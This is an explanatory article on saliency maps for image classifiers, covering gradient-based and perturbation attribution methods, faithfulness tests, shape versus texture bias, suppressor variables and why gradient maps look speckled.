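# Noise robustness of saliency maps and whether they track structural or superficial features

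## What does a saliency map measure?

A saliency map is an array of scores, one for each element of an input, meant to show how much each element matters to a model's output. The input is most often a photograph and the model an image classifier, a program trained on labelled examples to sort pictures into classes such as "gazelle" or "fireboat". In that case the map has one score per pixel and is usually viewed as a heat map laid over the photograph. Vision scientists use the same name for something different, a map of where human eyes land first in a scene. A red kite in a grey sky catches the eye whether or not a classifier uses it.

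Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute their outputs through a long chain of simple arithmetic, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading the numbers directly. Saliency maps are meant to help explain these decisions. If a network predicts a disease from a scan, for instance, a map might show the doctor which part of the scan led to the prediction. Whether a map is suitable for this use depends on what its scores measure, and attribution methods (procedures that produce a saliency map from a model and an input) do not all measure the same thing.

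### Scores and gradients

For an input $x$, a classifier computes a number $S_c(x)$, the score, for every class $c$, and picks the class with the highest score. Many networks then convert the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, worked with the scores before that conversion, because a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of its rivals fall. Their saliency map rests on the derivative of the score with respect to each input element. The plain gradient map is that derivative and nothing more:

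$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry of the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if one input value changed by a tiny amount and the others stayed fixed. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, and the size of each weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is far from linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it. The weights of that function are the derivatives, so their sizes are used to measure how much each pixel matters. A single backward pass computes all the derivatives. Simonyan and colleagues then took absolute values and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three channel values, giving each pixel one non-negative value.

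Two inputs are enough to see the arithmetic. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use a formula that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments:

$$C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$$

The plain gradient map is (1.05, 10), whatever the sums invested. An extra dollar therefore returns about ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. If a person has 100,000 dollars in the first investment and 1,000 in the second, the formula predicts a total return of 115,000 dollars, with 105,000 from the first and 10,000 from the second. (The paper prints 1,000 for the last figure, but its own total requires 10,000.) The first investment now ranks higher. These new figures come from multiplying each derivative by the value of its input, a method called gradient × input.

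One might want to know which inputs the output is sensitive to at the given input, or which inputs contributed to this output. Ancona and colleagues call the corresponding methods "local" and "global" respectively. Others, including Nielsen, Dera and colleagues in *Robust Explainability* (2021), use "global" for explanations of a model's behaviour as a whole, so "sensitivity" and "contribution" are safer terms.

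A contribution must also be measured against a baseline. The 105,000 dollars are the first investment's contribution compared with a baseline of investing nothing. For images, the baseline is usually a black picture. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out a problem this causes for methods that multiply by the input. If black is encoded as 0, a black pixel always scores 0, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even if the classifier recognises the ball.

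### Two ways of averaging gradients

SmoothGrad, the method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced, adds random noise to the input $n$ times, computes the plain gradient map of each noisy copy, and averages the results:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

The noise is Gaussian and independent for each pixel, and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is the smoothing scale. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues preferred a $\sigma$ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range from the lowest to the highest pixel value, and they saw little change beyond 50 copies. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) shows that a variant with squared gradients can give contradictory maps at different values of $\sigma$.

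Integrated Gradients also averages gradients, but over a different set of inputs. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, take the straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, average the gradient along it, and multiply each element's average by the distance that element has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

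The resulting scores add up to $S_c(x)-S_c(x')$, so the map divides the whole change in the output among the inputs. This property is called completeness. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient computations approximate the integral.

Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives 105,000 and 10,000 for the investment formula. SmoothGrad gives 1.05 and 10, because the gradient is the same everywhere and adding noise to the inputs doesn't change it.

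### Where sensitivity and contribution part

In a linear model one can always get from sensitivity to contribution by multiplying. Curved models take that away. Sundararajan and colleagues use a one-input example,

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

where ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, returns its argument if that is positive and 0 otherwise. As $x$ goes from 0 to 1 the output climbs from 0 to 1, and after that it stays flat, or "saturates". At $x=2$ the output is 1 and the gradient is 0. Gradient × input is 0 as well. Integrated Gradients, with a baseline of 0, meets a gradient of 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second; the average is one half, the distance is 2, and the score is 1, which is the entire output.

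Both numbers are correct. A small change to $x$ at this point does not change the output, but $x$ is the only reason the output is 1 instead of 0.

SmoothGrad averages gradients over nearby inputs, so it still measures sensitivity and does not close the gap. If the input can range from 0 to 2, a smoothing scale of 20 per cent is 0.4, and a noisy copy of $x=2$ lands on the sloping part of the function about six times in a thousand, which makes the SmoothGrad score roughly 0.006. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports a similar result from a larger regression test. Plain gradients and SmoothGrad both gave scores close to 1 to three inputs with linear effects, and although SmoothGrad's scores varied less, neither method recovered the inputs' effects on individual predictions.

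*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) proves that no saliency map can measure both sensitivities and contributions, under fairly weak definitions of the two. The difficulty is that a linear model with $D$ inputs has $D+1$ parameters, one weight per input and a constant, while a saliency map has only $D$ scores to represent them. In the investment example, sensitivities must stay the same whatever the sums invested, but contributions must change with those sums to add up to the capital.

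### Other attribution methods

Grad-CAM works inside a convolutional network, which scans an image with many small filters. Each filter's responses across the image form a grid called a feature map. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016, *Grad-CAM*) differentiate the class score with respect to the feature maps $A^k$ of the last convolutional layer, average each gradient over the grid to get one weight $\alpha_k^c$ per feature map, and compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k)$. The result has the same resolution as the grid, which is 14 × 14 cells in VGG and AlexNet, so it marks regions rather than individual pixels.

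*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which redistributes the output score backward through the network one layer at a time. A unit $k$ with relevance $R_k$ passes the share $R_k\,a_i w_{ik} / \sum_h a_h w_{hk}$ to each unit $i$ that feeds into it, where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight of the connection. These shares sum to $R_k$, so the total relevance stays constant from layer to layer. Ancona and colleagues proved that a common variant, ε-LRP, is equivalent to gradient × input when ReLU is the network's only nonlinearity.

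Perturbation methods change the input instead of computing gradients. Occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013), slides a grey patch across the image and records how far the class's probability falls at each position. The resulting map depends considerably on the size of the patch. LIME switches groups of neighbouring pixels on and off at random, fits a linear model to the network's outputs, and uses the model's coefficients as the scores. RISE covers the image with random masks and scores each pixel by the average output over the masks that leave it visible.

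Occlusion, LRP and Integrated Gradients are all meant to measure contribution, but they can still give different scores. Take the function $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, another example from Sundararajan and colleagues. Integrated Gradients credits the whole output of 1 to $x_1$. The Shapley–Shubik method, which switches the inputs from baseline to actual value in every possible order and averages the effects, gives each input one half. Occluding one input at a time gives each a score of 1, since removing either brings the output to 0, so the scores sum to twice the output. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that preferring one of the first two answers is "somewhat subjective". Ancona and colleagues showed more generally that, for the gradient-based contribution methods they compared and for single-input occlusion, the scores in every group of inputs add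 up to the effect of removing that group only if the model behaves linearly.

### Stability, faithfulness and the deletion test

Stability is how little a saliency map changes under changes that should not matter, such as slight noise in the input. Nielsen and colleagues treat it as a basic requirement that a small disturbance should barely change the map if it does not change the network's decision. Faithfulness is how well a map describes what the model's output depends on, and any claim of faithfulness has to specify the kind of dependence. For the saturated function above, a score of 0 describes sensitivity accurately but contribution poorly.

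Measuring stability requires two maps and a distance between them. Faithfulness is harder to measure because nobody has the correct map for a real network on a real photograph. *RISE* (2018) introduced the usual substitute, a pair of scores, on the grounds that human approval of a map is not evidence that the map shows the true cause of a decision. For the deletion score, one removes pixels from most to least important, typically by turning them black, and plots the class's probability against the fraction removed. If the map has identified pixels that matter, the probability drops steeply, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, one starts from an empty image and restores the pixels in the same order, and a larger area is better.

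Insertion and deletion scores can favour different methods. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) reports both for ImageNet photographs. RISE had the best insertion score, 0.50, against 0.34 for SmoothGrad and 0.28 for ε-LRP. On deletion, where lower is better, ε-LRP tied for the best score, 0.014, against 0.033 for SmoothGrad and 0.044 for RISE. One explanation, from *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), is that a spread-out map does well on insertion because it brings in useful secondary detail early, while a sharp map does well on deletion. To the extent this is true, the scores measure the map's shape as well as its accuracy.

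A deeper weakness is that a photograph with scattered pixels blacked out resembles nothing in the training data. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the probability may fall for that reason alone, whether or not the missing pixels carried the evidence. They could find no empirical test that separated the artefacts of altering the image from faults in the model or in the attribution method. *Making Sense of Dependence* prefers deletion to insertion because deletion starts from the real photograph and at first stays near it, whereas insertion starts from a black image. That is reasonable, but the advantage shrinks as more pixels are removed, and deletion also ends with a blank image.

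### From a steady map to learned structure

Faithfulness is hard to determine, so it is tempting to use stability as a substitute. Plain gradient maps often have random-looking speckles, and Smilkov and colleagues left open whether these reflect something true about the network or "more superficial factors".

One argument that a model has learned real structure is that its saliency map hardly changes under noise. Suppose a map for a photograph of a gazelle highlights the horns and the outline of the body, and both remain when somebody adds noise to the photograph or averages the map over noisy copies. According to the argument, mere speckle would have washed out, so the classifier must rely on what remains. On this reasoning, because horns and outline are part of the animal's shape, which is the same in sun and in shade, the classifier must have learned what gazelles look like and not some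 accident of the lighting or the grass.

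## What makes a feature structural or superficial?

The gazelle argument counts the outline of the animal as structure and the grass as an accident. Few people would object in the case of a gazelle. But researchers draw the line between structural and superficial features in at least four ways, and these do not always agree:

- By arrangement. Shape, order and timing are structural because they lie in how the parts of an input fit together. Brightness, colour and texture are superficial.
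- By spatial frequency, which is how finely brightness varies across an image. Broad patches of light and dark are structural, and fine grain is superficial.
- By information. A feature counts if it has a statistical association with the label, the answer the model has to predict.
- By cause. A feature is structural if it belongs to the thing itself, like the beak of a duck, and superficial if it is a shortcut, which predicts the label in the training data but not where the model is later used.

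Suppose a disease coarsens the grain of a tissue without changing the cells' outlines. A classifier that relies on the grain has learned a fine texture, which is superficial whether features are classified by arrangement or by frequency. But the grain is informative and the disease produces it directly, so a pathologist would want the classifier to use it.

A chest tube in an X-ray is nearly the opposite case. It has a definite shape and its presence predicts lung disease, but only because doctors insert tubes into patients they are already treating. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) gives chest tubes as an example of a shortcut. The gazelle argument infers cause (the classifier has learned what gazelles look like) from arrangement (the outline survives noise), but the chest tube shows that arrangement does not imply cause.

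### Shape against texture

In 2018 the common view was that convolutional networks assemble edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this view in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. An observer's answer, "cat" or "elephant", shows whether the observer relied on shape or texture.

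When people named one of the two classes, they went by shape 95.9 per cent of the time. ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so 22.1 per cent of the time, and three other networks did so between 17.2 and 42.9 per cent of the time. The share of shape answers depended heavily on the training pictures. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the style of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, its share rose to 81 per cent.

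*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises several objections to the cue-conflict test. The elephant skin also carries colour and pieces of contour, so it is not pure texture. It covers the background as well as the cat, which gives the texture class more of the picture. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. Preference also differs from reliance, because a network might follow the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues and still depend mainly on the other in ordinary photographs.

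Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy was left. They disrupted shape by cutting each picture into a grid and shuffling the pieces. A 3 × 3 grid breaks up the overall outline, and a 6 × 6 grid breaks up the parts too. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but keeps edges. The table gives the percentage of original accuracy that remained for twenty human participants and some of the networks, including CLIP ViT, which was trained on pictures together with text.

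| Observer | 3 × 3 shuffle | 6 × 6 shuffle | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97 | 76 | 98 | 100 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83 | 28 | 80 | 92 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94 | 62 | 87 | 95 |
| EfficientNet | 87 | 24 | 89 | 99 |
| CLIP ViT | 96 | 76 | 95 | 98 |

On these figures, ResNet-50 with basic training depends most on local shape, meaning the form of parts, and modern training reduces this dependence considerably. However, the comparison with texture is uneven, because the same paper found that the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18 per cent of the shape in a picture, while the bilateral filter leaves about 52 per cent of the texture. Some of the 80 per cent that ResNet-50 kept may therefore come from texture that the filter did not remove. An experiment that suppressed two cues at once still supports the conclusion, since networks did best when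 only shape remained and worse when only texture remained.

Part of the dispute is over what "texture" and "shape" mean. Geirhos and colleagues defined texture as a region whose statistics are the same everywhere, so a picture crammed with bottles is a texture, though a single bottle is an object. A texture in this sense can contain many small shapes. A network that recognises an elephant by the creases in its skin might therefore have been described as relying on texture in 2018 and on local shape in 2025. Testing whether a network uses shape requires specifying the scale of the shape. A saliency map that highlights the whole edge of a gazelle doesn't reveal that scale, because a network that used only short pieces of contour could produce the same map.

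Whether texture is superficial also depends on the kind of image. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical and aerial images as well. Smoothing texture lowered accuracy moderately on tissue slides and blood cells, and hardly at all on retinas and skin. It lowered accuracy substantially on all five collections of aerial images, presumably because fields and housing estates look more like patterns than objects. If so, texture is part of what a classifier should detect in these images, and it would be wrong to call it superficial.

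### Coarse against fine detail

Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from very broad to very fine, and Fourier filtering removes some of these waves. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, used it to alter pictures while leaving the objects recognisable to people. They reasoned that if a network is less accurate on the altered pictures, the network must have relied on surface statistics that people don't need.

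One experiment used two altered versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One version kept only the lower frequencies, and the other lost a random tenth of all frequencies. A 200-layer network trained on the original images misclassified 5.2 per cent of the original test images, 11.3 per cent of the randomly filtered ones and 23.4 per cent of the low-frequency ones. The largest gap came from a network trained on randomly filtered images, which misclassified 5.9 per cent of randomly filtered test images and 34.2 per cent of low-frequency ones. Training on all three versions together reduced the differences to under 2 percentage points.

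Jo and Bengio concluded that such networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of high-level concepts, and they doubted that the mixed training fixed this. Their results are stronger evidence that the networks learn surface regularities than that they fail to learn high-level concepts. The network trained on the originals plainly used fine detail, but it still classified 77 per cent of the low-frequency pictures correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent, so it had also learned something coarse. The claim that people recognise the filtered pictures just as well also rests on sample pictures, not on a test with human observers.

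Frequency is a poor proxy for arrangement. A sharp outline is a sudden jump in brightness and so contains high frequencies, while a soft shadow across a lawn is low-frequency but has nothing to do with what the picture shows. Burgert and colleagues found that a Gaussian blur that cut texture to 35 per cent of its original level also cut shape to 66 per cent, while the bilateral filter, which is designed to preserve edges, left 80 per cent of the shape.

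### Predictive features that look like noise

Some features predict the label well but mean nothing to a human viewer. The evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often invisibly, so that a network gets them wrong. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many of these alterations work by changing features that are real properties of the data.

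They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, the feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if some of the correlation remains after the worst change $\delta$ from a permitted set $\Delta(x)$, such as all changes below a certain size:

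$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma > 0$$

A useful feature that fails the second condition is a non-robust feature.

The worst change to an image can shift a feature much more than random noise of the same size. If a feature sums 10,000 pixels, independent random noise of size 0.01 in each pixel shifts the sum by about 1, because most of the noise cancels. An adversary who moves every pixel by 0.01 in the same direction shifts it by 100. A feature can therefore survive random noise quite well and still be non-robust in this sense.

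Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to learn from. They altered each training picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to another class, then relabelled it as that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to people might be labelled "cat". They then trained a new network on these seemingly mislabelled pictures and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs.

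With new classes chosen at random, the fresh network reached 63.3 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, a fixed rule determined the new class from the old one, so relying on anything visible in the pictures would give wrong answers on the test. The network still reached 43.7 per cent. It must have learned this from the small alterations, so these contained patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs and predict their class.

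Some adversarial examples work differently. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with similar results, but also studied alterations that fool one network and not other copies trained in the same way. When they flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured these pictures as in training, the network put about 86 per cent back in their true class. Ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false class about 95 per cent of the time. They think the alterations that fool only one network exploit blind spots in that network and involve no feature of the data.

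Non-robust features are as informative as any others, but they look about as superficial as a feature can. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model as long as the model relies on such features, and they count SmoothGrad among the methods that hide them. This may overstate how meaningless the features are to people. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed the label a computer would give to an adversarial image, and they did much better than chance on most of the images. Even so, a speckled region in a saliency map could look like noise to a person and still be exactly where the model's evidence is.

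### The suppressor example

A model can also need a feature that has no association with the label at all. Take two measurements,

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d,$$

where $s$ and $d$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the label is $s$. The first measurement contains the signal plus a disturbance, and the second contains only the disturbance. On its own, $x_1$ has a correlation of $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$ with the label, and the best linear guess from it leaves half of the label's variance unexplained. On its own, $x_2$ has a correlation of zero and is useless. Together they give the label exactly, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$.

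The gradient of this model is $(1,-1)$, so the two inputs matter equally when judged by the size of their gradients. SmoothGrad gives the same map, because it matches the gradient for any linear model. Removal tests also show an effect for $x_2$: setting it to 0 raises the mean squared error from 0 to 1, while setting $x_1$ to 0 raises it to 2. The suppressor can even have the larger weight. If the second instrument records the disturbance at half strength, so that $x_2 = d/2$, the best model becomes $x_1 - 2x_2$, and the suppressor has twice the weight of the informative input.

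Whether it is an error to credit $x_2$ depends on whether the saliency map is read as describing the model or the label. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2021), which builds on a 2014 paper by Stefan Haufe and others, gives a medical example. A substance in the blood marks a disease, and its normal level differs between men and women, although the disease is equally common in both. A good model subtracts the normal level for the patient's sex from the measured level. A saliency map that credits sex describes this model correctly, since entering the wrong sex would distort the diagnosis. But a doctor would be wrong to infer from the map that sex is related to the disease, which is the label here.

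Wilming and colleagues accordingly separate the features that influence the model, here both, from those related to the label, here only $x_1$. They propose a criterion by which a feature counts as important only if it is statistically dependent on the label:

$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

An attribution method that obeys this rule has what *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) calls the statistical association property. Many methods break the rule. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a two-input problem like the one above. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME and the usual form of SHAP (a method based on Shapley values) all gave the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the disturbances in the two inputs were correlated.

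One of the methods that gave it exactly zero was the activation pattern, which replaces each weight with the covariance between that input and the model's output. In the example above, these covariances are 1 and 0. Some brain researchers already use this correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

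The methods that succeed all use the statistics of the data. They have to, because no procedure that examines only the model's function can tell a suppressor from an informative feature. Suppose that $x_1$ and $x_2$ are now independent, each with variance 1, and that the label is their difference. The best model is again $x_1 - x_2$, with gradient $(1,-1)$, but $x_2$ is now informative because it has a correlation of −0.71 with the label.

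The practical argument for the criterion is that people act on explanations. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that changing a suppressor may change the model's output without affecting the real-world target. But an engineer who wants to know what happens when the second instrument fails needs a map that assigns importance to $x_2$, and the criterion would remove $x_2$ from the map.

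The criterion can also miss features that matter only in combination. Suppose each pixel is independently black or white with equal probability, and the label is 1 exactly when two particular pixels differ. Neither pixel alone is associated with the label, so the criterion would classify both as unimportant, although together they fully determine it. Similarly, the information in a shape often lies in how its parts are arranged, not in any single part. Wilming and colleagues acknowledge that their definition takes features one at a time and leave interactions to later work. For images, the criterion makes more sense when applied to a whole feature, such as "the two pixels differ", than to separate pixels.

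### Causes and shortcuts

Suppressors and shortcuts are easy to confuse on a saliency map because either can highlight an area outside the object. A suppressor improves the model despite being unrelated to the label, whereas a shortcut is related to the label, often because some third factor affects both. For example, the decision to treat a patient links the tube to the disease. Clark and colleagues, who tested attribution methods on pictures with artificial watermarks, note that a model that relies on such a link can fail when the link changes or disappears.

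People have to judge whether a link between a feature and a class will hold elsewhere, because the training data cannot settle it. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked online workers to make this judgement. They call a feature "core" if it is always part of the object and "spurious" if it only tends to occur with it, like fingers in pictures of sticking plasters. The workers looked at 1,160 visual features that a network used for 232 ImageNet classes, and judged 160 of the features spurious. Singla and Feizi then added noise to the marked regions and measured the effect on other networks. For pictures of drakes, noise in any of the spurious regions lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-50 by more than 40 per cent, while noise in any of the core regions lowered it by less than 5 per cent.

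This works for ducks and sticking plasters because everyone knows where the object ends. It would not work for the diseased tissue, because an untrained worker can't tell whether the grain is part of the disease. "Part of the object" is also only a rough substitute for "causal". Neither a hospital gown nor the swelling around a tumour is part of the tumour, but a doctor would want a classifier to detect the swelling.

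### Naming the changes

The word "structural" is too vague to test by itself. A testable claim about structure must name the feature, the changes it survives and the changes that destroy it. Jo and Bengio specified only the first kind of change, one that should leave the object intact, and checked whether accuracy dropped.

For the gazelle, the claim might be that the classifier relies on the curve of the horns, which survives changes to the lighting, background and coat color, but not cutting the horns into small pieces and shuffling them. Any part of this claim could be false. The tissue's grain survives moving or rotating the sample, and even shuffling large pieces of the picture, but blurring destroys it. Fine random noise may destroy it too, so a saliency map for this classifier that barely changed under heavy noise would be suspicious.

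## Why do gradient saliency maps look noisy?

A plain gradient map of a photograph typically shows bright specks scattered over both the object and the background. The specks could be an artefact of how gradients travel back through the network, which may add a pattern that has little to do with the picture. Removing them would then improve the map. They could also be accurate, because the network depends on fine detail, and removing them would then hide part of what the model does. Smilkov and colleagues did not settle the question in 2017, and researchers have since found evidence for both explanations.

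Each speck in a gradient saliency map is a real derivative, which a computer calculates exactly apart from rounding. But a derivative describes how the network responds to a very small change in the input, and the network may respond quite differently to a change large enough to see.

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, tried to show that the specks are inaccurate. They replaced the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training picture with a 10 × 10 patch of random pixels, which could not help classification, and trained a convolutional network on the altered pictures. The network's accuracy barely changed, but its gradient maps still had nonzero scores inside the patch. Kim and colleagues took this as proof that gradient maps can be inaccurate.

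That conclusion is too strong, because the patch can be unrelated to the label and still affect the output, as a suppressor can. Kim and colleagues themselves suggest that networks let irrelevant features through instead of filtering them out. If they are right, a map that highlights these features describes the model correctly.

### Two meanings of frequency

Most papers on this question call the speckle "high-frequency", but the word has two meanings here. One is spatial frequency, which applies to a saliency map just as it does to a photograph. The other is the frequency of the model's output as a function of its input. If a plot of the output against a single pixel's brightness wiggles rapidly or has sharp corners, the model has high frequencies along that pixel's value.

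A model can have one without the other. Consider

$$f(x)=\sum_i w_i x_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x)=\sin(x_1+\dots+x_n),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are +1 and −1, arranged like a checkerboard. The output of $f$ is a straight line in every pixel, with no wiggles at all, yet its gradient map is a checkerboard, the finest pattern an image can hold. The output of $g$ oscillates as any pixel brightens, yet all its pixels have the same derivative, so its map is a uniform grey.

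Different filters remove the two kinds of noise. Blurring the map would erase the checkerboard of $f$ and make it look as if no pixel matters, but it would not affect the map of $g$. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over random changes to the pixel values, leaves the checkerboard intact and multiplies the map of $g$ by $e^{-n\sigma^2/2}$. With $n = 10{,}000$ pixels and a smoothing scale of $\sigma = 0.1$, this factor is practically zero.

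Mehrpanah and colleagues proved in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that taking a derivative also exaggerates high frequencies in how a model's output varies with a pixel's value. For example, in the function $\sin x + 0.01\sin(1000x)$, the second term never contributes more than 0.01 to the output, but its slope reaches 10, while the slope of the first term never exceeds 1. A gradient map of such a model would be correct at every point but would mostly show the second term, which hardly affects the output.

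### Checkerboards from pooling and striding

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) note in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* that gradient-based methods are fast but usually score poorly on faithfulness, especially for convolutional networks. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) attribute the poor scores to high spatial frequencies in the gradient. They computed the Fourier transform of each saliency map, averaged the amplitudes over 1,000 images, and averaged over all directions to get one amplitude per frequency. They call this curve the method's Fourier signature. Its slope is steeply negative if the maps contain mostly broad patches and near zero if they contain a lot of fine grain.

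Gradient methods produced maps with much more high-frequency power than methods that only query the model's output, such as occlusion and RISE. Grad-CAM was in between. Part of this difference comes from the methods themselves. Occlusion gives every pixel under a patch the same score, so it could not produce speckle even if the model depended on single pixels.

The stronger evidence comes from following the gradient backward through the network. Convolutional networks shrink their feature maps in stages, often by max-pooling, which divides a feature map into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. On the way back, the whole gradient goes to the cell that had the largest value. If a 2 × 2 block receives a gradient of 4, max-pooling sends 4 to that cell and 0 to the other three, while average pooling, which keeps the mean, sends 1 to each cell.

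Striding, the other common way to shrink a feature map, means moving a filter more than one cell at a time. A filter three cells wide that moves two cells at a time covers every other cell twice and the rest once, so the gradient tends to alternate as well.

Muzellec and colleagues found that a checkerboard appeared in the gradients of a ResNet-50, and high-frequency power jumped, each time the gradients passed back through max-pooling or a strided convolution. An untrained ResNet-50 with random weights had nearly the same power profile, so the pattern does not depend on what the network has learned. Replacing the max-pooling and strided convolutions with average pooling reduced the high-frequency power considerably but did not eliminate it. In VGG16, an older convolutional network, max-pooling with a stride of 1 added less high-frequency power than max-pooling with a stride of 2, while a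 stride of 4 added no more than a stride of 2.

These experiments establish that the architecture produces a good part of the speckle. They leave open whether the speckle matters to the output.

### Filtering the gradient

To find out, Muzellec and colleagues used the gradient to predict how the output changes after a small step $\varepsilon$. They removed all spatial frequencies above a cut-off $\kappa$ from the gradient and measured the error of the prediction:

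$$\zeta(x,\kappa)=\big\|\,f(x+\varepsilon)-\big(f(x)+\varepsilon\,\nabla_{\kappa}f(x)\big)\big\|_2$$

Here $\nabla_\kappa f$ is the filtered gradient. The cut-off ranged from 224, which removes nothing, down to 5, which leaves only the broadest patterns. Even heavily filtered gradients predicted the output almost as well as the full gradient. Shuffled gradients, random noise and a gradient of zero did much worse. For ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and ViT (a vision transformer), the shuffled and zero gradients had roughly ten times the error of the most heavily filtered gradient.

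Muzellec and colleagues' result depends on the direction of the steps, so their conclusion that the gradient's high frequencies carry no information and count as noise is too strong. To first order, the output changes by the sum of each pixel's step times its derivative, and each spatial frequency contributes separately to this sum. If the step is smooth, the fine part of the gradient contributes nothing, so removing it does no harm. But an adversary who follows the gradient pixel by pixel takes a step that exploits the detail the filter removes.

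The same paper turns the filter into a method, FORGrad, which removes the high frequencies from the gradient before an attribution method uses it. The best cut-off varies between networks and attribution methods, so FORGrad picks the one with the highest average faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet photographs:

$$\kappa^*=\arg\max_{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{insertion}(x,\kappa)-\text{deletion}(x,\kappa)\big]$$

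For one set of gradient × input maps, the best value was 10. At 80 the maps were still scattered patches, and at 5 they were too diffuse to read. The table gives faithfulness scores before and after filtering on a separate set of 1,280 photographs.

| Method | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient × input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
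| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |
| RISE, not filtered | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

The gains on ResNet-50 are large and bring gradient methods close to RISE. Filtered plain gradients for 100 images took about a second, compared with 626 seconds for RISE. SmoothGrad gained even more than the plain gradient, which suggests that averaging over noisy inputs had left much of the spatial noise in place. Elsewhere the gains were mostly small, and Integrated Gradients got worse on ConvNeXt.

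These scores are weaker evidence about the model than they look. FORGrad sets its cut-off to maximise the same score that the table reports. Testing on new photographs guards against a cut-off that happens to suit the first set, but insertion and deletion scores may still depend partly on a map's shape.

Muzellec and colleagues checked for a bias towards smooth maps by scoring random blobs and then the same pixels scattered over the image. The blobs scored −0.018 and the scattered pixels 0.041, so smoothness alone did not raise the score. Because the blobs were placed at random, however, the check does not rule out that smoothness helps a map that already highlights roughly the right area.

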